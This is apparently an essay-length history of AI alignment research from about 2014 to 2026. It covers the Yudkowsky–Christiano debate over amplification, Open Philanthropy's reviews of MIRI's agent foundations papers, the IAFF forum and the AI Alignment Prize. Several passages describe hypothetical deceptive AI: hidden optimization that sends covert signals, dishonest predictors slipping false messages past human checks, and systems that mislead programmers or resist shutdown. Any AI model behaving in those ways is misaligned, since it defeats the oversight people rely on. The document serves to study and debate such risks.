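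Christiano would object that one bad crash-test summary needn't ruin the car review, because the people above it can notice that it looks odd. More importantly, he thought misalignment came from particular pressures to optimize, such as training that rewards an AI for getting approval by any means, rather than occurring at some fixed rate. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens," he told Yudkowsky. Without such pressures to optimize, 1,111 clumsy helpers might produce a useless answer, but they wouldn't be trying to deceive anyone. He wanted a system in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment".

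Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He would have trusted a copy of Christiano that differed only in being 5 IQ points dumber, but he didn't believe training would produce such convenient errors.

### Hidden optimization

Yudkowsky was more worried about helpers that had aims of their own. His example was a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it and see that it works, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as vary the computer's memory activity to send out cellphone signals. Ordinary training rewards behavior people can measure and doesn't penalize extra behavior they can't see.

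A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, which is why Yudkowsky found Christiano's idea exciting. But he thought perfect imitation was harder than superhuman ability. A program that plays Go exactly like a historical master, well enough to fool a scholar, is harder to build than one that beats the master. An AI able to imitate people perfectly would therefore be a dangerous superintelligence before amplification started. If developers settled for an imperfect imitation that people couldn't distinguish from the real person, it might do anything that people couldn't detect.

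Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he had never depended on it. He had two other methods in mind. One was to have a smarter overseer, produced by amplification, examine the AI's thinking as well as its answers. The other was to look for the situations in which an AI would behave worst, or to understand its workings well enough to show that it wouldn't behave badly. Both were unsolved research problems. Christiano said he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if Yudkowsky could show him that either was impossible.

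They also discussed an older scheme, which Yudkowsky remembered from a conversation. Developers would train a million different predictors of human behavior, hope that at least one was honest, and test the predictors against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky calculated how much human work this might take. In his example, a quadrillion messages pass through the tree, and for a billion of them, a dishonest predictor assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a false version. About a thousand false messages will get through, but each test against a real person shifts the odds against that predictor by only one part in a million. It takes a million tests to cut the odds by a factor of 2.7, and seven million to cut them by about a thousand. With a million predictors to sort out, he arrived at 14 million tests. Each test requires a person to think for a day, so the tests would take about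 38,000 years of work.

Christiano thought that a clever method could catch each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of tests. By 2018 he had given up on the scheme anyway, because he doubted that even a million predictors would be enough. A commenter suggested saving work by starting with a disagreement between two predictors about the answer at the top of the tree, then following it down through the helpers to the question that caused it. In the tree of 1,111 people this takes at most three steps down, and only the last question has to go to a real person. The method misses any disagreement that doesn't change the answer at the top.

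By the end, Yudkowsky thought the plan would work only for people who already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, and said he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that would align an AGI either. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but thought MIRI faced them too. To him, working on decision theory or logical uncertainty instead looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties", unless MIRI planned to do without large-scale machine learning. A LessWrong commenter thought this misdescribed Soares, who expected an aligned AGI to combine ordinary machine learning with parts that looked quite different.

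In the same discussion, another commenter described a thought experiment they had worked out with Christiano. It asks whether aliens could train people who are trying their hardest to be helpful, correctable assistants well enough that they give significant help without causing a catastrophe. This is a good test of Christiano's claim that a roughly correctable agent will tend to become more correctable, because the assistants have the right intentions but only a rough idea of what the aliens value. The commenter and Christiano still disagreed about how easy the training would be.

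### Following the argument

*List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano* (Rice, 2018) collected the exchanges in chronological order on another site, the Cause Prioritization Wiki. It is dated 21 March, five days after Yudkowsky wrote his challenge. Until then, a newcomer would have had to find the proposals on Medium, objections to them on Arbital, and Taylor's account on IAFF, where replies needed the members' approval.

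Even experts could lose track of MIRI's position. In the discussion of Taylor's account, Wei Dai described MIRI as planning to have its first AGI work out what humanity as a whole would want. Taylor reminded him that Yudkowsky now preferred an AI with a limited task. Dai said he had noticed the change before but forgotten it, and he didn't think Yudkowsky had ever written down why he changed his mind. Dai also found it strange that so few people commented on Christiano's ideas online, and had asked for invitations to MIRI's workshops in case the real discussion was happening there.

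Yudkowsky had similar trouble. He warned that he might be criticizing a "straw misunderstanding" of Christiano, and several of his objections were to things he remembered Christiano saying in person, including the million predictors. A single website wouldn't have recorded those conversations or made the argument simple. After MIRI put both sides on one page, a reader called Eli posted notes, mostly for his own benefit, that broke Yudkowsky's case into nested alternatives. According to the notes, exact imitations need enormous computing power and are already superintelligent, while inexact ones lead to further problems.

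So scattering the writing across venues mainly took up readers' time and left them with outdated versions of each side's views. It is less likely to have caused the disagreement itself. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano was hopeful about checking AI systems, understanding their internal workings and training them on deliberately difficult cases, while MIRI wasn't. Many of their differences were still "messy", and nobody had made them precise.

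### After 2018

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length again in 2021, mainly about how quickly AI would transform the world. In a February 2018 essay on his other blog, The Sideways View, Christiano had predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. That means a period of growth at about 19% a year before growth reaches 100%, so people would see the change coming. Yudkowsky responded to the essay in a live chat on 14 September, and the two then discussed it. MIRI published the transcript on its blog that November.

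Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains how steady progress could still come as a shock. In its example, an AI's IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. The jump from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the jump from 66 to 200 changes everything. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy before then, so economic output might give little warning.

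Both men looked for evidence in recent AI results. Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, contradicted Christiano's view if the report was true. He also counted one chart as an "iota of evidence" on Christiano's side. Transcripts also appeared on the EA Forum, where one reader found the series long and difficult and directed others to a shorter exchange in the LessWrong comments.

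They still disagreed about alignment. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said in 2021 that a bad employee wasn't a bad metaphor for a misaligned AI, and that some other alignment researchers might disagree. He has also objected to Yudkowsky's comparison of training to evolution, which produced people who use contraceptives. Christiano thinks selective breeding is a closer comparison, because a breeder can watch for the traits they want and choose accordingly. Yudkowsky called the post containing this objection a solid contribution. A reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book complained that it contained no answer to the objection.

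A later commenter on the 2018 exchange argued that language models made Yudkowsky's view of imitation look much worse, since he had called a faithful imitation of human behavior "a pretty huge ask". The models do show that a machine can write like a person without being a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky's harder condition was that the imitation should stay good when developers assemble thousands of copies into a strange bureaucracy, and fluent writing is little evidence of that.

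The two sides remain far apart on the overall risk. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a commentator puts the MIRI leadership's estimate of the chance of disaster above 90% and says its strategy is to try to stop AGI research entirely. The commentator puts Christiano's estimate well below that, though above those of most optimists. Christiano may have moved towards Yudkowsky on takeoff speed. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says he gave a slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. This report is second-hand, and it isn't clear when he said it.

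Some researchers are now more optimistic about the safety of imitation than either Yudkowsky or Christiano. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that an advanced program trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. Three of the arguments are Yudkowsky's or Christiano's, including one Christiano made in 2016 while working out how to build a safe AI from imitations.

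## How outside reviewers judged the research, 2016 to 2017

Christiano was also one of the experts who helped Open Philanthropy decide in 2016 how much to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy was the large funder whose doubts MIRI had reported to its donors. Its review is the best evidence from these years on the rigor of agent foundations work, because most of the reviewers had no stake in that work and many of their reports are public.

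### Five results and twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff, since it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute, and it avoided older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its four technical advisors, might have worked on. The other three were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

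| Result | State in 2016 | Outside reviewers | Verdict on technical quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Published | 1 | Impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Draft | 2 | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Finished | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Finished | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
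| Logical induction | Not yet written up | None | No overall verdict |

The outside reviewers in the table add up to seven, one fewer than Open Philanthropy's total. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the logical induction result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's AI safety work, heard it presented and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

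Open Philanthropy assessed how much progress MIRI had made and how far the research would reduce the risk from AI. It compared the work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was studying would be crucial to reducing that risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

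MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made real progress. If that is right, the poor verdict is weak evidence against the research, and MIRI had no quick way to show a competent stranger that the research was good.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the award to August 2016. Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had little to do with the five results. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its own assessment could easily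 be wrong.

### Sound mathematics for doubtful purposes

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains separate evidence on rigor and relevance, because the two groups of reviewers were given different questions. Outside reviewers had to say how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. Advisors could choose whether to comment on technical quality, and their section on significance for AI safety was labeled "most important".

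Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on HOL, a logic that proof-checking programs use, did best on rigor. They wanted software to be able to check a proof that its own replacement is safe. Gödel's theorem rules out a system that can fully verify its own reliability, so each replacement has to use slightly weaker assumptions than the last. To allow three rounds of replacement, their system has to assume that three enormous infinite sets exist, one inside another, and its successor can then allow two rounds. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away, and called the paper "exceptionally well-written". The reviewer added that nobody had yet tried the method on software that updates itself, and that Fallenstein and Kumar didn't seem to have built the proof checker this would require.

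One advisor thought the HOL paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. They expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and so thought a problem about machines that prove theorems probably wouldn't arise. Another advisor shared this doubt but thought the paper was about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

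The reviews of "Inductive Coherence" divide in much the same way. The paper is about logical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. A sensible person who can't compute the digit would put the probability at about 1 in 10. The paper defines a standard for estimates that improve with more computing, and gives an algorithm that meets the standard.

An outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to care about this particular standard. The algorithm's running time was also doubly exponential. If its nth estimate took 2^(2^n) steps, the number of steps for the tenth would have 309 digits. Someone who stopped early would not know how close the current estimate was to the final one.

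An advisor explained that this matters for safety because a system that would eventually correct itself could meet the standard while still being certain of something false, and it might act on that belief in the meantime. A system that misses a pattern but accounts for its uncertainty could be perfectly safe. The advisor preferred research like that on Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, in which researchers found that a popular algorithm systematically overestimates how good its situation is and then corrected the problem.

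Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of this. He agreed that "Inductive Coherence" needed natural examples, and said that neither it nor the paper on delays was very compelling alone. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respected the logical relations between claims, while the one in the paper on delays learned from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. Surprisingly, the simplest methods for doing these two things were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Soares also argued that even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress, because the earlier ideals of reasoning that MIRI started from couldn't be computed at all.

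During the review, an advisor also caught a small mistake on MIRI's blog, where Soares had written that the axioms of probability force anyone to assign 0 or 1 to a statement they could in principle deduce. The advisor objected that this holds only for "coherent" distributions, which respect all the logical relations between statements. Soares conceded the point and said he had meant those.

On relevance, Soares denied that MIRI wanted to build AI systems out of theorem provers. He said logic was the best available tool for studying how a machine should reason about computations it can't finish. He agreed that people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems. He suspected that the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first,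 questions that more refereeing of the proofs wouldn't have settled.

### Dewey's 10%

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its reservations in more detail. Daniel Dewey (2017) did so that July in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, posted on the EA Forum. "Highly reliable agent design" (HRAD) was a name for MIRI's attempt to describe good reasoning and decision making completely and from first principles. It included work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and the problem of trusting successors.

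Dewey began with the best case he could find for MIRI's view that theory should come first. The argument was that designers without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even minor ones could be catastrophic once a system is too capable for people to intervene. He compared the research to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

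He thought mature HRAD research would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research, and a 10% chance after allowing for other research.

His first reason was that he couldn't find a case where a complete description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, the ideal agent that critics had attacked when IAFF opened. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired them, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that.

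Dewey also thought that HRAD would have more admirers among AI researchers if it were very promising. MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style, which might have discouraged researchers. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of them, and academics had taken up other MIRI topics, including corrigibility. The best evidence against Dewey's argument was his own example of MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers supported it. He said that case was different because he knew a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously and thought well of it.

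Finally, Dewey expected more from training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he based largely on Christiano's writing. If it worked, HRAD would have little to add. He still wanted somebody to fund HRAD research, because other funders would probably neglect it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to do it.

### The replies

Soares called Dewey's summary decent but disagreed about what "minor mistakes" meant. He meant early choices that look small and are hard to undo, and wasn't asking for bug-free code. His example was the decision in the 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He also said that a careful AGI project would most likely fail by getting stuck, or by seeing plainly that its system was misaligned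 and having no idea how to fix it. Dewey found this particularly helpful, since his version of the case had depended on dangers nobody could foresee.

He asked which foreseeable failures HRAD would prevent. A reply on MIRI's behalf listed some, such as a system that misleads its programmers, but said research problems usually didn't match failures in a simple way. MIRI expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once. This may be true, but it makes the research hard to test, because no particular failure would show that it hadn't worked.

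Another commenter complained that HRAD had no experiments to test its ideas. Dewey thought such experiments were possible. AlphaGo, for example, has to estimate the result of a search too large to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty, so MIRI's theory might predict how such programs fail.

A commenter who could judge only from published writing worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's because it had received less than a tenth of the online discussion. Christiano accepted the basic point, but replied that his proposals were easier to criticize because they were more concrete, and that he was already writing code. He also expected MIRI to run into many of the same problems, so he thought researchers should start with those. For example, the ideal reasoners MIRI studied could be unreliable in much the same way as trained systems.

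A critic in the same thread said that Open Philanthropy's four advisors might share a blind spot, because all of them either had a background in machine learning or favored an approach based on it. Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started on MIRI's approach before moving away from it. The critic answered with a list of people from IAFF, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski, Vadim Kosoy and Sam Eisenstat.

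The people best able to check MIRI's proofs had gathered on IAFF, but most of them already thought the problems were worth working on. Three people on the list, including Demski, had joined MIRI since the review. This left funders with very few potential reviewers who were both expert and independent.

### One favorable review

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy didn't name. It said the researcher was interested in AI safety and that the field generally regarded them as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work.

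Dewey had written a few months earlier that he didn't know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind. One strong advocate was enough for Open Philanthropy to make a much larger grant, but it remained skeptical of the research because of most of its advisors' opinions. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had since made other grants in the field.

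The review is good evidence that logical induction impressed a strong researcher with no obvious stake in it. But Open Philanthropy explained the larger grant in a few paragraphs, after writing thousands of words about the smaller one, so readers couldn't tell whether the reviewer admired the proofs, the choice of problem or both.

### Conferences and workshops

Academic referees also checked the work. Referees for a full conference paper usually look for errors and ask whether the result is new, while workshops tend to review more lightly and often accept unfinished work.

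People who wrote on IAFF published several full conference papers. Fallenstein and Kumar published one at Interactive Theorem Proving in Nanjing in 2015. Two more appeared at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016. One, by Armstrong and Orseau, was on programs that accept interruption. The other, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein, was on how agents that reason about each other can all give some probability to what the others will really do. An earlier paper on the same approach, by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, had appeared in 2015 at LORI, a logic conference. A short version of logical induction followed in 2017 at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. But "The Value Learning Problem", Soares's paper on teaching an AI what people want, was a workshop paper. According to MIRI (2016), he would present it at an ethics workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference,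 instead of at the symposium that had originally accepted it.

This is a respectable record for a handful of researchers, but it is hard to say how much credit IAFF deserves, because the same people wrote the posts and the papers. One advisor had treated a central idea of the HOL paper as not yet peer-reviewed, but Soares pointed out that he and Fallenstein had presented it at an AGI conference in 2014, before the forum opened. The referees had no reason to ask whether the theorems would make AI safer.

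### Too many changes at once

If MIRI's work did become more rigorous after 2014, the new forum is only one possible cause. MIRI also had more money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a quick overview, put its budget at about $1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy's figure a year later was about $2 million. MIRI spent some of the money on hiring mathematicians, and full-time researchers have more time to polish a proof than volunteers do. The subject of the work also changed in May 2016, when MIRI moved half of its team to problems closer to machine learning.

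The reviews can't show how much each of these causes mattered. Open Philanthropy deliberately chose papers by newer staff and didn't compare them with anything from LessWrong. Its reviewers also read finished papers, so they couldn't tell whether forum members had caught any flaws in earlier versions. A fair test would need similar authors working on similar problems in both places, and judges who didn't know where each piece came from.

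### Agent foundations in 2026

The argument about relevance continued after the grants ended. *Plausible cases for HRAD work and locating the crux*, a 2020 LessWrong post, examines what someone would have to believe to make HRAD the main priority in alignment. A commenter suggested that researchers start from the questions they will eventually have to answer and choose those they can already work on without bringing AGI closer. In August 2026, a LessWrong retrospective on the field still linked to Dewey's post.

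The advisors had thought agent foundations least likely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. It looks less useful now by that standard, because the most capable systems of 2026 are built with deep learning and AI researchers' forecasts have moved earlier. Work on corrigibility, which academics had liked from the start, has lasted better, and people are still proving theorems about the shutdown problem.

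These developments don't show that Soares was wrong about the danger. He had expected that the first very powerful systems would probably arrive before anyone understood how they reason, and thought aligning them would then be extremely hard. Someone who still believes this, and no longer expects the theory to be ready in time, has a reason to try to stop AGI research instead, which is now the strategy of MIRI's leadership.

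## Who read these sites and who was able to join them

Open Philanthropy had trouble finding independent experts to review MIRI's papers, which suggests that few people outside MIRI's circle followed the research closely. Visitor counts for the narrower sites are scarce. Andreev remembered Arbital's mathematics pages having 50 to 200 readers a day. For the other sites, the evidence of readership comes from comments, a reader survey and the entries to an open contest.

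### Ten days in July 2015

MIRI wanted new contributors to be able to find IAFF and join it directly, according to the forum's launch post, *Welcome, new contributors!* LessWrong now hosts IAFF's old posts among its own, so readers can compare the two sites over the same days. Of fifty consecutive posts from 13 to 22 July 2015, five look like IAFF posts. They have no label, but one author's name now appears only as "IAFF-User-83", and the other four posts cover the kind of mathematics and decision theory MIRI worked on.

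| Post | Author | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| "An Idea For Corrigible, Recursively Improving Math Oracles" | jimrandomh | 5 |
| "Waterfall Truth Predicates" | Abram Demski | 2 |
| "Binary Search UDT" (a link) | Joanna Morningstar | 1 |
| "A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals" | Sam Eisenstat | 1 |
| "The shutdown problem" (a link) | IAFF-User-83 | 0 |

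Five people wrote these posts. None of them was Fallenstein, Soares or LaVictoire, who had written most of the posts in the launch announcement, and Demski hadn't yet joined MIRI. Two of the posts were links to other sites, one to the mathematics department at Queen Mary University of London. Nonmembers could contribute only through links, so these two probably came from newcomers whose work had received the necessary Likes.

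Outsiders were therefore getting in four months after the launch, but they found little conversation there. The five posts have nine comments between them. In the same ten days, Stuart Armstrong's informal "Examples of AI's behaving badly" got 41 on LessWrong, and a post about donating $10,000 to something called the Immortality Bus got 79. (Ten days are too few to estimate how much of IAFF MIRI's staff wrote over its whole life. The launch list is no better for this, because MIRI chose what went on it.)

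Comments are also a poor measure of careful reading. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, January 2015) extended a model of agents that can reason about programs like themselves. The Alignment Forum's copy has one comment, which Cole Wyeth left years later. Wyeth pointed out that a step in the proof depends on a technical property of the space involved, then explained why the space has that property. Mathematical forums exist to provide this kind of check, but this one came long after IAFF had closed.

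### What LessWrong's readers were reading

In the spring of 2016, 3,083 people answered a survey of LessWrong's "diaspora", meaning its users and the communities they had moved to. One set of questions asked how often they read various blogs. These are some of the answers:

| Blog | Regular readers | Had never heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 63.7% | 10.1% |
| Yudkowsky's Facebook page | 18.6% | 14.3% |
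| LessWrong | 13.4% | 0.7% |
| Overcoming Bias | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Minding Our Way, Soares's personal blog | 8.7% | 53.1% |
| GiveWell's blog | 4.4% | 28.5% |

The survey's list of sites didn't include IAFF, Arbital, AI Impacts, MIRI's blog or Christiano's blogs, so it can't show how many people read them. The organizer had asked acquaintances for suggestions and filled in the rest from a general impression of what the community read. The absence of the alignment sites is therefore weak evidence that they weren't prominent even within that community. The results for Soares's blog suggest the same, since more than half of the respondents had never heard of it, although he was running MIRI at the time. But he wrote there mainly about motivation, so people interested in MIRI's mathematics had no particular reason to know it.

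The sample is also biased, because people chose whether to answer and mostly heard about the survey through communities descended from LessWrong. A logician who read only IAFF would probably have missed it. The choice of communities seems to have affected the results too. *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis*, which covers the same survey, reports that women made up 16.2% of respondents, up from 11.9% in 2014, and suggests that the share rose because the newer survey reached beyond LessWrong. A few answers were careless or untrue. Twelve people claimed to read, at least sometimes, a blog that the organizer had invented.

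The survey is more useful on what LessWrong's readers wanted. For a possible successor to the site, 31% wanted less focus on AI, 13% wanted more, and the rest were happy with the existing amount. Moving the mathematics elsewhere would have pleased more readers than it annoyed.

Few of these readers wrote anything on the open site either. Just over half had never registered an account, 85% hadn't commented in the past year, and 3.5% had ever posted in Main, the section for longer pieces. When respondents described what had been wrong with the community at its best, "unwelcoming" tied for the most common complaint, with twelve mentions. That is a small number for a survey of this size, but some people clearly didn't feel able to contribute despite LessWrong's low formal barrier.

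### An open contest

In November 2017, *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz was a blogger, and Slepnev had prompted IAFF's creation three years earlier. Christiano supplied the money and made the final decisions.

An entry could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. It had to be the entrant's own work, first appear online between 3 November and 31 December, and deal with AI smarter than people. Entrants needed no invitation or member's approval and could submit by posting a link in the comments or sending an email. The organizers offered feedback on early drafts.

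Some entrants were already researchers, but others clearly weren't. One revived a blog that had been inactive for four years. Another, who was still learning the subject, compared alignment to parenting because the usual paperclip stories didn't seem persuasive. Other readers repeatedly voted down a third entrant's proposal to raise AI agents in a virtual world and release the one that behaved most like Gandhi.

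A newcomer named Ben heard in a talk that MIRI's corrigibility paper was a good place to start. He drafted an extension of the paper's method for making an AI indifferent to its shutdown button, and submitted it early to find out whether he was on the right track. The organizers emailed him, and he later posted a version that he said handled the shutdown of sub-agents better. The subject was well within IAFF's rules, but a beginner with an unfinished draft might have waited a long time there for a member's Like.

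The organizers received over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for, and tripled the prize money. They then ran three more rounds:

| Round | Period | Entries | Prizes | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | 12 (participants) | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

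Established researchers won most of the prizes in the first two rounds, but unknown writers could also win. According to the announcements (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano 2018; Mowshowitz and Slepnev 2018), MIRI researchers won four of the eleven prizes, and people with no affiliation won three. The Foundational Research Institute won two, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute won one, and Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter shared one for a long paper from the Australian National University and DeepMind.

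The prize also influenced people who hadn't entered. In the comments on the first results, one reader admitted ignoring the original announcement. Seeing the winners prompted this reader to start working on alignment, because it gave the impression that "Serious Real Researchers actually want input from random amateur LW readers like me". The reader had once argued with one of the winners on LessWrong and thought of them as an equal. Another commenter hadn't realized until the winners were listed that a blog post could count as an entry. The rules had allowed both of them to enter from the start.

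The place of publication mattered too, because a discussion tends to gather in one place even when its organizers advertise it in several. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *Announcement* of the first results drew 68 comments on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, where it appeared as an excerpt with a link, it got one comment, from someone who wanted the winners' names in the excerpt. Readers presumably clicked through and commented on LessWrong, so the difference doesn't measure how many people each site reached.

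### Three routes into the field

Vanessa Kosoy was already among the recognized IAFF experts listed by Dewey's critic in 2017, and she was affiliated with MIRI by the first prize round. She won in each of the first three rounds, for a total of $11,500. Her third prize was for an essay explaining her research agenda. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) called the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic.

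In the discussion of the final round, Kosoy wrote that without the prize she probably wouldn't have written this essay, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem. IAFF's standards suited that preference but gave her no reason to explain her choice of problems to strangers. She also offered to spend about four hours a week mentoring new researchers, and asked how to let them know.

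Alex Mennen had no affiliation when he won $2,000 in the first round of the contest. One of his posts was about working out the goals of a simple agent, such as a program that plays a game. He recalled having the idea before the contest at AI Summer Fellows, a 2017 in-person training programme for prospective alignment researchers, and developing it later.

Alexander Turner came closest to the open forum's ideal of a stranger who arrives with a good idea. He was a student researching the design of molecules when he started thinking about how to stop an AI from causing harmful side effects. He had the core idea within an hour of thinking about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that lists research problems, and then developed it for five to ten hours a week. His proposal, whitelisting, gives an AI a list of permitted kinds of change and penalizes any others. For example, an AI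 permitted to move a vase but not to turn it into shards would have a reason not to knock it over.

A commenter called Abram, presumably Demski, told Turner that "clinginess" looked like the most damaging flaw in the proposal. A clingy AI tries to stop *everyone* from making changes that aren't on its list, because it considers itself responsible for any broken vase. Turner thought solving this would be worth his whole summer, but he found a solution after about five hours of work on a flight to Portland. The two posts won him $2,500 in the third round, and his next idea won $7,500 in the fourth.

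Demski's criticism is the sort of help IAFF's founders hoped specialists would give each other. Turner got it on the open site, where he could post without permission. But only an expert could have given it, so he still depended on one taking an interest.

### Why people stopped entering

By early 2019 the number of entries had fallen by about three-quarters, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) ended the prize. Entries fell even though the average payment per entry rose from less than $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth.

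One entrant guessed that about thirty people had tried their luck at the start and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. Others felt they were competing with salaried professionals. An organizer attributed the decline in entries mostly to the novelty wearing off. A commenter argued that fewer entries would improve everyone's chances, so the number should level off above zero. The organizer replied that nobody would do good work for just a chance at $5,000, and that the prize would lose prestige as entries fell, which would discourage more people.

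The organizers had also tried to do two things with one prize. Rewarding the best work meant paying people who would have done it anyway. A reader complained about this when a 67-page paper already in progress won the second round. The funder, evidently Christiano, replied that he wanted a world in which good alignment work reliably paid. If the prize rewarded only work it had caused, every winner would need to pretend that the prize had prompted theirs. This is a good defense of the prize as a source of income for researchers, but it doesn't help a beginner who concludes that the professionals will always win.

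After reading these comments, an organizer decided that a competition was the wrong way to bring people in. He thought beginners needed small, steady rewards, and he suggested paying people to study and to mentor. A commenter doubted that money would produce more mentors, since almost everyone able to mentor was already busy with research.

### A small field

IAFF may have been quiet because few people were able to contribute, and the shortage of mentors supports this explanation. If only a few dozen people in the world could say anything useful about logical uncertainty, a forum for it would have been quiet whatever its rules. Even MIRI had only a handful of full-time researchers at the time.

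Activity on LessWrong in July 2015 also fits this explanation. Two of Armstrong's more theoretical posts from the same ten days seem to have been written for LessWrong, and one got three comments while the other got none. People who were willing to discuss AI systems behaving badly had little to say about "self-referential convergence criteria", even though anyone could comment on the site.

A contest in early 2022 provides a rougher comparison. Christiano's Alignment Research Center posed a hard technical question, inviting proposals for getting an AI to report what it knows. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists 30 proposals by the first deadline from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. The contest offered more money than the earlier prize, and the field was better known by then, but the problem was much narrower, so a lower turnout would not have been surprising.

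The small size of the field therefore probably explains most of the lack of comments on IAFF's posts. It doesn't explain why dozens of people who hadn't been posting on IAFF entered the 2017 prize. Some of them had philosophical or strategic ideas that IAFF's rules excluded, and interest in AI had grown since 2015. Others, like Ben, had ideas that IAFF would have allowed. The prize gave them a deadline, a chance to win money and, perhaps most importantly, organizers who had promised to read their entries.

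Keeping that promise was a lot of work for a field with so few experts. Three people had to read more than 40 entries of very uneven quality, and before the second round they warned that they might not be able to give as much feedback. IAFF members could ignore a link, which saved them this work but left some newcomers without an answer. Opening the forum to everyone would have removed the need for two Likes, but the same few people would still have had to write the replies.

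## The return to a shared site, 2017 to 2026

Newcomers came to the AI Alignment Prize through LessWrong, which relaunched on new software in late 2017. The relaunch also let LessWrong's developers build a members' forum without taking the discussion away from everyone else. They could set up another website that used the same accounts and database but showed only some of the posts.

IAFF was the obvious candidate. Its software was hard to maintain, and its team talked with Arnold and his colleagues for several months about moving to LessWrong's code. According to the EA Forum wiki (2020), the replacement, the Alignment Forum, was first tested on 10 July 2018 and officially launched on 29 October.

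In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) told readers of MIRI's blog that IAFF would close within weeks. Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, had worked with MIRI to copy IAFF's posts to the new site and redirect the old links. Contributors received an email about importing their posts, and names such as "IAFF-User-83" may belong to people who never replied. The copies stayed open to comments, so Cole Wyeth could fill in a step of Fallenstein's 2015 proof years later.

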